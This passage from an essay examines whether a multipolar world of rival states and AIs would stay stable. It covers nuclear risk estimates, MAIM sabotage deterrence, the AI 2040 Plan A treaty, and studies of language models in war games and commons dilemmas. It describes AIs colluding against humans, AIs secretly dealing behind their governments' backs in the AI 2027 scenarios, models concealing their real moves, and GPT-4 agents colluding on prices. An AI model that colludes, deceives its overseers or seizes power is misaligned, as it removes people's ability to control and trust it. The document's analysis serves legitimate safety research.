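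This complicates the 2001 argument, in which Yudkowsky took the superiority of weapons over defences as a reason to expect war. In the nuclear case, the lack of a defence protected both sides, because the attacker could not prevent retaliation either. Peace depended on whether the victim's weapons could survive an attack, even if its cities could not.

A missile shield can therefore make war more likely. If the attacker in the example could also shoot down nine in ten of the surviving missiles, each of the original 1,000 would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, and the chance of a completely successful first strike would rise from 1 in 23,000 to about 37 per cent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each of them to 200 interceptors at two sites, and two years later they halved the number. One of the LessWrong readers tentatively suggested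 that this was the kind of cooperation Russell had failed to expect. But the treaty cannot fully explain the absence of war. The United States left it in 2002 and no war followed, perhaps because American defences were still far too thin to stop a Russian attack.

Luck also played a part. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers on a Soviet submarine that American forces were harassing considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and by most accounts one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. The threat of retaliation discourages a deliberate attack, but a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them as soon as it receives a warning, even though the warning may be false.

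### The yearly risk of nuclear war

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford University, broke the risk into steps in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in fifty years that could have set off a crisis like the one over Cuba, or 6 per cent a year. One of the three did. He guessed that such a crisis has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading somebody to use a nuclear weapon, and that this has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the low figures gives

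0.06 × ⅓ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002,

or 0.02 per cent a year, and the high figures give 0.5 per cent.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler examined a different route to war, a launch prompted by a false alarm, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They modelled how often warning systems raise false alarms, how often those alarms survive each stage of checking, and how likely a leader is to launch in response. Their 90 per cent range for the annual probability of such a war was roughly 0.02 to 7 per cent.

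For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed about a hundred nuclear experts and some forty "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said about 4.5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over 21 years, these estimates come to 0.22 and 0.05 per cent a year.

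If each rate stayed constant, the chances of avoiding such a war would be:

| Estimate | Yearly risk | No such war in 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, low | 0.02% | 98% | 90% |
| Hellman, high | 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| Barrett and colleagues, low | 0.02% | 98% | 90% |
| Barrett and colleagues, high | 7% | 0.07% | practically 0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.05% | 95% | 79% |
| Nuclear experts | 0.22% | 80% | 33% |

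Hellman estimates the risk of a full-scale war that grows out of a crisis, while Barrett and colleagues estimate the risk of a war that starts by mistake, and either could happen. The peace since 1949 is little help in choosing between the estimates. If the risk were 4 per cent a year, the chance of going 77 years without a war would be only about one in twenty. The record is therefore evidence against the top of the highest range, but it is easily consistent with all the other rates in the table.

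At the experts' rate, the accumulated risk takes about 160 years to reach 30 per cent, and at the superforecasters' rate about 750 years. Until then, the divided world would be a safer choice than a single AI with a one-off 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. The comparison also understates the AI's danger, because a war that killed ten million people would leave most of humanity alive to recover, whereas people might never recover from a hostile superintelligence.

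However, all of these figures describe a world in which no state can disarm another. AI might change that by locating nuclear-armed submarines, or by making possible the nationwide missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 not to deploy.

### Sabotage in place of retaliation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a state with the only superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might escape nuclear deterrence altogether. They expected rivals to sabotage that state's AI project first, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to bombing data centres and power stations. Because each side would know this, neither would make an open bid for dominance. They called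 this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival has done any harm, whereas a nuclear power promises to strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compared this with American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear bomb. They also claimed that MAIM would only need to hold for some years, until states could set up something more stable, while mutual assured destruction has helped to prevent nuclear war for most of a century.

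For this to work, a state has to see what its rival is doing, recognise when the rival has gone too far, and be able to stop it without starting a larger war. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against a similar but longer list of conditions from the study of deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, published the essay, but it presents such essays as their authors' own views.

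### Seeing the rival's project

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off enormous amounts of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also described security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so a capable intelligence service could probably learn a great deal about these projects.

But finding the building is easier than knowing what the AI inside it can do. Even developers fail to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. Foreign spies would have to judge all this from a distance. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, also argues that reliable observation is harder than the original proposal assumes.

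Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis found this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, and it would need a credible threat to get the inspections that let it see. The only way out he could think of was to threaten other targets, such as AI projects that were not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI, which is closer to blackmail.

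Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence can start with ordinary spying and move to inspections later. They doubted that governments would accept inspectors in their data centres without some pressure. This is reasonable up to a point, and arms control did develop in roughly that order, with spy satellites first and on-site inspectors later. But governments could count missile silos in satellite photographs from the beginning, whereas photographs of a data centre don't show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next AI.

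### Deciding when a project has gone too far

The main threshold Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do all the research on the next generation of AI. Abecassis thought this was almost the last moment to react. If the recursion takes days or weeks, rivals may notice it only after it has succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that in most projections it would take months to years, leaving time to interfere.

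Abecassis also worried about "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the line in steps so small that no single step justifies an attack. AIs' help to AI researchers grows gradually, so there may be no particular day when the research becomes fully automatic. He considered drawing the line earlier, around the abilities that would make a recursion possible. But AI tends to improve at many things together, so a model that programs better for ordinary customers will usually be better at AI research too.

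Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a threat doesn't need a precise line to work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, gave a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful.

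These examples show that a vague threat can work when everybody can see the forbidden act. Millions of people would notice if the grid failed. A rival's progress towards automated research is gradual, with no clear line and no visible event. A government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could keep assuming that the line was still some way off, and a nervous one could decide that its rival had already crossed it.

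### Stopping the project

Abecassis doubted that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. If an attacker corrupts a model during training, the developers can return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was a great success for a cyberweapon, but it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Computers spread across many places, with different hardware and owners, would be harder to destroy. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

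If a project loses one month of work in every three to sabotage, a year's progress takes eighteen months. That delay could matter a great deal to a rival six months behind. The delay wouldn't help if both sides lost the same amount of time, or if the danger was that neither knew how to control its AI.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the supply of advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They accepted that a project could protect itself, but said this would take so much time and money that it would fall behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to keep data centres somewhat vulnerable. Delaney suggested that supporters build the centres in remote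 places and stop short of the highest level of computer security. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself called for strict measures to keep advanced AI away from terrorists.

### Making the threat large enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, raised the further question of why a government should halt its AI project when threatened with an attack on it. The government loses the project whether it halts or ignores the threat and suffers the attack.

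The difficulty is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a government values winning at 100, and counts a halted project and a sabotaged one both as 0. It should then race however small its chance of getting through, because it has nothing to lose. If sabotage also brings an extra cost *c*, and the government has a chance *q* of getting through, racing is worthwhile when

100*q* > *c*(1 − *q*).

A government that gives itself a 20 per cent chance of winning will race unless *c* is above 25. The attacker therefore has to threaten something beyond the AI project that is worth more than a quarter as much as winning, which is a great deal if the prize is permanent control of the world. Abecassis reached the same conclusion, arguing that MAIM begins as deterrence by denial, in which the threat is that the project will fail, but has to become deterrence by punishment to stop a determined rival. Strategists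 usually consider deterrence by punishment more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. If the attacks concentrate on the riskiest methods, such as recursion, developers have a reason to choose safer ones. And a state that keeps going despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. Rivals could then justify what the two called "sober next steps", which might include war.

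### Keeping the conflict small

Supporters and critics of MAIM agree that an attack could escalate. Rehman and colleagues feared that a state with poor intelligence about its rival would attack too early, and they called the threat of attack unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a bid for total dominance is the unilateral act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They also argued that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that an agreed ladder from mild to severe attacks at least gives both sides chances to stop. This is the security dilemma again, since each government believes it is defending itself.

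It is hard to say how much of the danger comes from the race and how much from the theory. Hendrycks and Khoja are surely right that a state that feared for its survival would think about sabotage even if nobody had written about it. But a published doctrine that treats certain research as close to an act of war could also make a government more willing to attack, as Hanson had warned about talk of total war.

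Delaney divided the argument into three claims and estimated each on the condition that the ones before it held. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. He gave a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and another 60 per cent that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together:

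0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent.

With 10 points more for each claim the answer is 39 per cent, and with 10 points less it is 15.

Delaney doubts the first claim partly because even a superintelligence might not be able to disarm a nuclear power completely. Command systems can stay disconnected from any network, and an attack by swarms of tiny drones might still leave dozens of warheads. If so, superintelligence would not give its owner complete control, and nobody would need to bomb a data centre to prevent it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique written with Delaney, Wildeford pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which also makes total dominance less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn such a small gap into an overwhelming one. Christiano and Kokotajlo had the same disagreement about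 the value of a lead, though they were discussing companies rather than governments.

Researchers at RAND have since looked for less aggressive approaches. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposed that the two powers combine mutual restraint and assurances with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drew on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American technological progress. Resilience resembles a secure second strike more closely than MAIM does, because a country that expects to withstand an attack has less reason to strike first. But the country has to know what it is preparing to withstand, which is difficult if only a superintelligence could invent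 the weapons.

### When the AIs are the armed parties

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argued that even an AI with good aims would want weapons of its own if those aims were ambitious enough. An AI that wanted to protect everyone on Earth, for example, would need to be able to reach everyone, and so to defeat anyone in the way. They defined militarisation broadly, as creating the means to kill an opponent or change his will without negotiating, so planting software in a rival laboratory's computers would count.

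They listed the enemies such an AI would have to consider: nation states, other research teams, other AIs, possible future rivals, and its own makers, who can switch it off. It might worry most about the other teams. If 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random moments within the same year, the second would finish about eight hours after the first. A team that heard of another's success might also switch on its own AI before it was ready, leaving two unfinished systems improving themselves at once.

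Turchin and Denkenberger thought the usual picture, in which the first superintelligence wins without a fight, leaves out the period before it is far ahead. A smaller difference in power could mean a more violent struggle, because neither side can win easily. They also expected preparations for war to change an AI's purpose. Their example was the Soviet Union, which set out to improve workers' lives but spent a large part of its resources on the Cold War.

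The argument gives an AI a reason to arm itself, but not necessarily to fight. States have had the same reason to arm for centuries, and most are at peace most of the time. Two nuclear powers of similar strength have so far deterred each other, which is the opposite of what Turchin and Denkenberger expected from small differences in power. The argument also applies only to aims without limits in space or time. An AI that wanted to run one hospital well would have little use for an army unless someone threatened the hospital.

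Two armed AIs might also make a deal. Rival AIs do so in both endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025. In one ending, neither the American nor the Chinese AI does what its makers intended. The two AIs agree to divide the future between them and present the deal to their governments as a peace treaty, to be enforced by a successor they design together. People celebrate the end of the arms race, but the successor later kills them. In the other ending, the Americans keep control of their AI. It makes a deal with the Chinese AI without Beijing's knowledge, and the Chinese AI helps overthrow its own government without bloodshed.

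Yudkowsky had told Hanson that AIs might compromise with one another and leave people out, and the first ending applies this idea to states. Deterrence depends on each government commanding its own weapons. Once the weapons can negotiate for themselves, peace between them is no longer good evidence that their owners are safe. The scenario can only show how this might happen, and it depends on both governments giving their AIs enormous power before learning how to check them. Separate experiments have tested how present-day AI systems behave when researchers put them in command of rival states in a simulated crisis.

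### Plan A

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, followed this with *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments act earlier, released in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040*, which the group calls Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the steps. Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to hold even if both try to cheat:

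1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
3. They move these chips to data centres that the other side may inspect.
4. They set a limit on how capable any AI may be and raise it together, up to the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s.
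5. They pause there for several years, while enormous numbers of these AIs work on how to make a superintelligence safe. Guards and other AIs watch them the whole time.
6. Around 2040, if people have become very sure of the AIs, they hand over what the scenario calls the "sovereignty layer". The AIs could refuse a president's order to launch nuclear weapons without cause, for example, but people would still decide everyday policy.

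The schedule balances two dangers. The project estimates that a government hiding 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them, so the parties can't wait for ever. Agreements also break down. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years in practice before the United States left it.

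Fast economic growth further strains the balance. If American output grew by 150 per cent a year and Chinese output by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The scenario therefore keeps the fastest growth in special zones that all the parties monitor.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* focuses on what happens if the agreement fails. It compares the pause to holding back a fire while filling the city with dry wood, because the parties hold back AI programs but keep adding chips, reaching about 100 times as many by 2033 and another 100 times that by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. So a take-off that would last a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

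Under the agreement, each side could destroy the other's computers if it cheated. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within easy reach of the rival, and each country's chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending permission. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. A country that suffers a nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating. But if China caught the United States cheating and bombed the data centres in Mongolia, the United States would bomb those in Canada. China's computing power would then fall from more than half of America's to a tenth, because the chips each country keeps in storage would still reflect America's earlier lead. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

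Forethought suggests, as one remedy, letting reliable AIs bomb the data centres on their own when they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable, but it would also create the risk of a launch on a false alarm, which Barrett and colleagues studied. If such a system had a 0.1 per cent chance each month of mistaking something innocent for cheating, it would have about an 11 per cent chance of destroying much of the world economy by mistake within ten years.

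Forethought still supports slowing down in principle, and leans towards holding back chips first and letting programs improve slowly. That would leave less room for a sudden jump in AI ability if the agreement broke down. But better ideas leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and AIs built by adding chips may be easier to understand than AIs built by improving programs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario explains in detail how the two governments could watch and destroy each other's computers, but gives them no procedure for making decisions together. They would need one every time somebody proposed to raise the limit.

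### Does rivalry end in one power anyway?

The AIs that hold the nuclear weapons at the end of Plan A are close to being a singleton, although the world reaches this arrangement by treaty. In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong argued that nearly every plausible path leads to something similar. Permanent rivalry would require hostile powers to keep building better AIs and pointing missiles at each other forever, even after they had spread into space, without any of them ever gaining and using a decisive lead. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and that a full-speed race would more probably end in a war that somebody wins. He expected even a cooperative coalition to monitor or disarm countries that refused to give up their nuclear weapons or secretly made biological ones.

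He didn't welcome this prospect, and would have preferred governments to stop AI development before it came to that. But he asked why a power or coalition that had secured the peace should go on to build a superintelligence, since the race would be over and the main excuse for haste gone. He thought a large number of AIs of about human ability could keep the peace and prevent anyone from building a stronger AI, if they were as trustworthy as decent people. That is a fairly narrow job, and it requires far less wisdom than designing a superintelligence whose values would shape everything afterwards. He suggested a pause of about a century, with an end date set in advance so that it would not become permanent by default.

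This separates a monopoly of force from a superhuman mind, which the Sysop combined. It still requires trust, because the peacekeeping AIs would have to be too strong for any major power to throw out, so they could also seize power themselves. One reader doubted that AIs could be wise enough to keep their purpose for a hundred years yet not wise enough to oversee the next step. The author answered that he would trust a well-meaning person to keep an oath, but not to design his successors.

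Other readers questioned the starting point. One cited a suggestion by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, that a single power seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. A commenter on one of Ngo's posts had added that writers on AI tend to say that multipolar worlds would collapse without showing that they would. The system of sovereign states, which historians often date from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, has lasted for nearly four centuries, and species of plankton have competed for far longer without one taking over.

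A reader replied that about 300 states shared the Holy Roman Empire in 1648, and about seven share the same territory today. This is good evidence that small powers disappear, but weaker evidence that only one will be left, because the process has so far stopped at seven. The decline was also uneven. Napoleon's wars caused most of it, and only 39 German states remained in 1815. The seven now live in peace under agreements they chose to join. But the system of separate states lasted through two world wars and the destruction of many of its members, so its survival shows that a divided world can persist but does not show that it is safe to live in.

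Whether the world tends towards a single power also depends on how often unity breaks down. Suppose a divided world has a 1 per cent chance each year of coming under a single power, and a united world has the same chance of splitting up. In the long run, the world would be united half the time. Empires have usually formed and broken up in this way, and American dominance had already weakened considerably by 2026. If the yearly chance of splitting up fell to 0.01 per cent, the world would be united 99 per cent of the time. Machines that watched everyone and could not be overpowered might reduce it that far, but they would also keep a cruel ruler in power, as Bostrom had feared.

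## Whether many AI systems would check one another

People who favour a multipolar world hope that AIs will restrain each other much as states, firms and courts do now. An AI that tried to seize control would face all the others, along with the people they work for. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that AI systems could control one another as institutions do. The Foresight Institute's book chapter *Welcome New Players* quotes a similar view from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He thought a great many AIs were far more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than a single AI was to become a billion times more powerful than everything else.

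### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann gave the fullest version of the argument in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They claimed that civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence, and explained this with a thought experiment that Miller had devised with Drexler. In it, somebody passes problems through a window into a closed box and offers rewards. A box of algae and fish can turn light into food and will mostly ignore the rewards. A box with a clever person inside solves a wider range of problems, and one with a whole industrial civilisation inside solves vastly more.

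Civilisation has no overall goal, but Peterson and colleagues thought it tends to grow in directions people like, because so many dealings within it are voluntary. Two people trade only if each expects to gain, so voluntary dealings roughly push the world towards changes that economists call "Pareto-preferred", which make somebody better off and nobody worse off. They argued that new AIs should therefore join as further participants, working for many owners with different aims. Anyone designing a perfect ruler instead would first have to settle what humans really want, which philosophers have failed to do for thousands of years.

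The three agreed with Bostrom that a fast take-off is more likely and more dangerous than a gradual one, although this argument seems better suited to a gradual one. They answered that anyone who can give the first superhuman AI the right goals can also prevent it from taking over, and that the builders should use that ability to spread the technology among many owners at once. This is a good answer if the builders can control the AI and disagree only about what goals to give it, but if they can't control it, they will be distributing copies with the same fault.

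They also argued that civilisation has shown it can survive superintelligences of a kind, since it has lasted for centuries with large corporations and states inside it. But corporations consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. Foresight Institute concedes part of this, noting that people are bad at hiding their motives and feel ashamed when they break rules, and that much of civilisation's stability depends on those limits. Its chapter calls the prospect of agents with an unlimited ability to fake "frightening".

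### Computers that are hard to break into

AIs can hold one another to agreed rules only if the computers that enforce the rules are secure. Peterson and colleagues wrote that engineers have known most of the necessary methods since the 1960s and 1970s. The main one gives each program only the permissions its job requires. For example, a program that sorts photographs can open only the photograph folder, so a fault in it cannot empty a bank account.

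It is hard to get people to adopt these methods because the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on weaker foundations. A small company gains little from better security while attackers prefer bigger targets, and once it grows, it can afford to manage the damage. The three doubted that even a major attack would bring reform, since frightened managers would probably spend more on the familiar methods that had just failed. They hoped that secure systems would develop alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as cities make buildings safer against earthquakes when owners renovate. Their best example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security and withstood a team of expert attackers. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers say.

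For physical weapons, they revived Drexler's "active shield", a network of machines that watch for attacks and watch each other. It would reveal what it saw to humans only when it detected a warning sign from a list everyone had agreed on. The design would be public, and all the powers would switch it on at the same time. Once running, it would hold an effective monopoly of force and keep dealings voluntary.

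The Sysop was supposed to do the same job, but no single mind or owner would be in charge of this shield, so no single flaw or ambition could turn it against everyone. The powers would have to reach that point safely, though, and whichever is ready first may prefer to strike before the others are ready. The three saw "no simple answer" to this danger, which also makes states consider sabotaging each other's AI projects.

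They also expected human work to lose most of its economic value, so they suggested giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. Yudkowsky had also imagined giving everyone an equal share of the solar system, with a Sysop to enforce it. Without a Sysop, the rights are worth something only if the AIs that mine the asteroids respect them.

### Superhuman services with limited jobs

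Drexler went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), questioning whether superhuman ability requires an agent with its own aims. He described a world of AI services, each doing a particular task with a fixed amount of time and computing power. One service might design a bridge, another look for weaknesses in the design, and a third estimate the cost, while people decide whether to build it. Other services would do AI research, so progress could become very fast without any single system that improves itself and pursues long-term plans.

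Drexler also explained how people could use AIs they don't trust to check one another. People would choose systems with different designs, training and information, prevent them from remembering earlier dealings with each other, and reward them for finding mistakes. A system trying to deceive people would then have to rely on a guess that all the others would go along with it.

This makes a large conspiracy very fragile. If each of *n* AIs independently has a probability *p* of exposing a plot, the chance that nobody does is

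(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If 50 AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a plot, it stays secret about once in 200 times. This assumes that each AI decides independently. If all 50 are copies that reason alike, the plot may stay secret nine times in ten.

The usual objection to Drexler is that customers want agents. A company that has to connect a hundred services and approve each step may lose business to one that gives a single AI a goal and a budget. Drexler denied only that people needed to build such agents, not that they could. Developers have since put much effort into agents that work for hours or days without help, so showing that a world of services is possible is not enough to show that it will come about.

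### Making defence cheaper

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focused on the balance between offence and defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He argued that people should speed up the technologies that protect them without putting anyone in charge of everyone else, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. His examples include better protection against airborne disease, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He pointed to Switzerland, where mountains made the country hard to conquer and so helped its people to govern themselves.

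Buterin's approach can start now and is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. But defenders have to protect everything that matters, because an attacker needs only one way in. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that defence might not be ready in time. He suggested a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Because this would add a very centralised power to a decentralised plan, he wanted several international bodies to share control of it, and he wanted it to apply to all large computers or none.

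The same year, Buterin criticised *AI 2027*, the scenario in which rival AIs make a deal and later kill everyone. He objected that the leading AI in the story becomes far more powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that people with good AIs of their own would have vaccines, sensors and secure computers that they lack today.

Buterin, Drexler, and Peterson and colleagues all rely on roughly the same claim, that no AI can seize control while comparable AIs are watching it and defence takes few resources. A gradual take-off would help keep the AIs comparable, and better technology may reduce the resources needed for defence. But the other AIs also have to want to stop a takeover attempt, and Yudkowsky thinks they would gain more by joining it.

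### Why the watchers might join in

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that a community of AIs would be no more trustworthy than one AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he returned to his warning to Hanson that AIs might compromise with one another and leave people out. He thought this was the obvious outcome if twenty superintelligences with different goals lived beside humanity. The AIs could study each other's programs to work out whether a partner would keep its promises. Humans couldn't follow such reasoning, so they could neither check the AIs' promises nor make promises the AIs could check. In his view, a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as a single agent.

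The AIs wouldn't need to share any goals. They would only need to prefer dividing the world to fighting over it. Suppose the twenty own 95 per cent of everything, or 4.75 per cent each, and people own the remaining 5 per cent. If the AIs take it and share it equally, each ends up with 5 per cent. That is a small gain. If a failed attempt would cost an AI everything it has, it should join only if the chance of success *p* satisfies

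5*p* > 4.75,

or *p* above 95 per cent. If people still own half of the world, each AI would double its wealth by helping to take that half, and a chance above 50 per cent is enough. So the temptation is greatest while people own a lot, which is also when they can best defend themselves. Later the prize is small, but people may no longer be able to make failure costly.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for minds that can read each other's intentions. Today's AIs consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read intentions from them. An AI might find it just as hard to predict a rival as clever as itself. The argument also assumes that none of the twenty AIs cares about people. One that did could warn people or refuse to join the agreement. But AIs may not need proof of each other's intentions to cooperate, since people form gangs and cartels without it.

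### Conflict in simulated crises

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and others, divides the failures of groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, the agents want the same result but get in each other's way, like two self-driving cars that swerve in the same direction to avoid a crash. In conflict, their aims differ and they harm each other. In collusion, they cooperate at someone else's expense. To check one another, AIs would have to avoid all three, working together against a wrongdoer without fighting needlessly or taking the wrongdoer's side.

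Researchers have studied all three with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These studies show how the models behave in situations people put them in, but they can't show what an AI with real power to lose would do, because none of the models had soldiers, property or legal authority of its own.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another study that year, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

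*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. In each game, two models led rival nuclear superpowers in a crisis. Every pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an action and secretly chose their real one, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

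In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Threats seldom deterred the opponent, which stepped back only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most peaceful choice any of them made was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times.

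All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one at random, to imitate accidents. Both times, the model had chosen an extreme step just short of all-out war.

The models behaved differently under a deadline. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without one that it lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline it won six out of eight, sometimes with a sudden nuclear escalation in the last turns. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and were unprepared. This is a problem for having AIs watch each other, because an AI that judges another by its past behaviour can make the same mistake. Payne notes that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may account for part of the difference.

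The games also made peace less rewarding than it is in the real world, because they had victory conditions and every game ended with a winner. Two real governments can both gain from a settlement. The models may have been imitating the Cold War strategists in their training data. The high rate of nuclear use also doesn't mean that AIs of every design would fight. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats. Claude's game against its copy ended on turn 7, after a nuclear strike on turn 4.

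### Sharing a lake

Other experiments have tested whether AIs can hold back for the common good when nobody is threatening them. In GovSim, a simulation Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five agents share a resource such as a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and afterwards they can talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time. If each tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, and the third catch empties the lake.

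Most of the models emptied the lake of fish. Even the best avoided collapse over the twelve simulated months in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents seem to have failed mainly because they didn't work out how their catch would affect the lake later. They did better when they could talk to one another, and better still when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

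More capable models should find the arithmetic easy, but they may not be more generous. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave models a related game, in which each agent decides how much to pay into a common fund and may join a group that punishes those who pay too little. Some ordinary models cooperated well, but models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, often did worse because they let others pay.

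A watchdog is a common good in the same sense. If twenty AIs would each gain from stopping an aggressor but only the one that acts bears the burden, each may wait for another to do it. Human societies usually solve this by paying somebody to keep watch. The developers of these models have released several generations since, so neither experiment is a reliable guide to how current models would manage a shared lake or divide the work of keeping watch.

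### Agreements nobody asked for

Collusion is the most direct threat to mutual checking. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. They told each agent to earn as much as it could in the long run, without suggesting cooperation or giving the agents a way to talk. Prices still rose above the competitive level. An agent that sees its rival's price every day can learn that a price cut starts a price war, and so avoid cutting its own price. Small changes in the instructions' wording changed how far prices rose.

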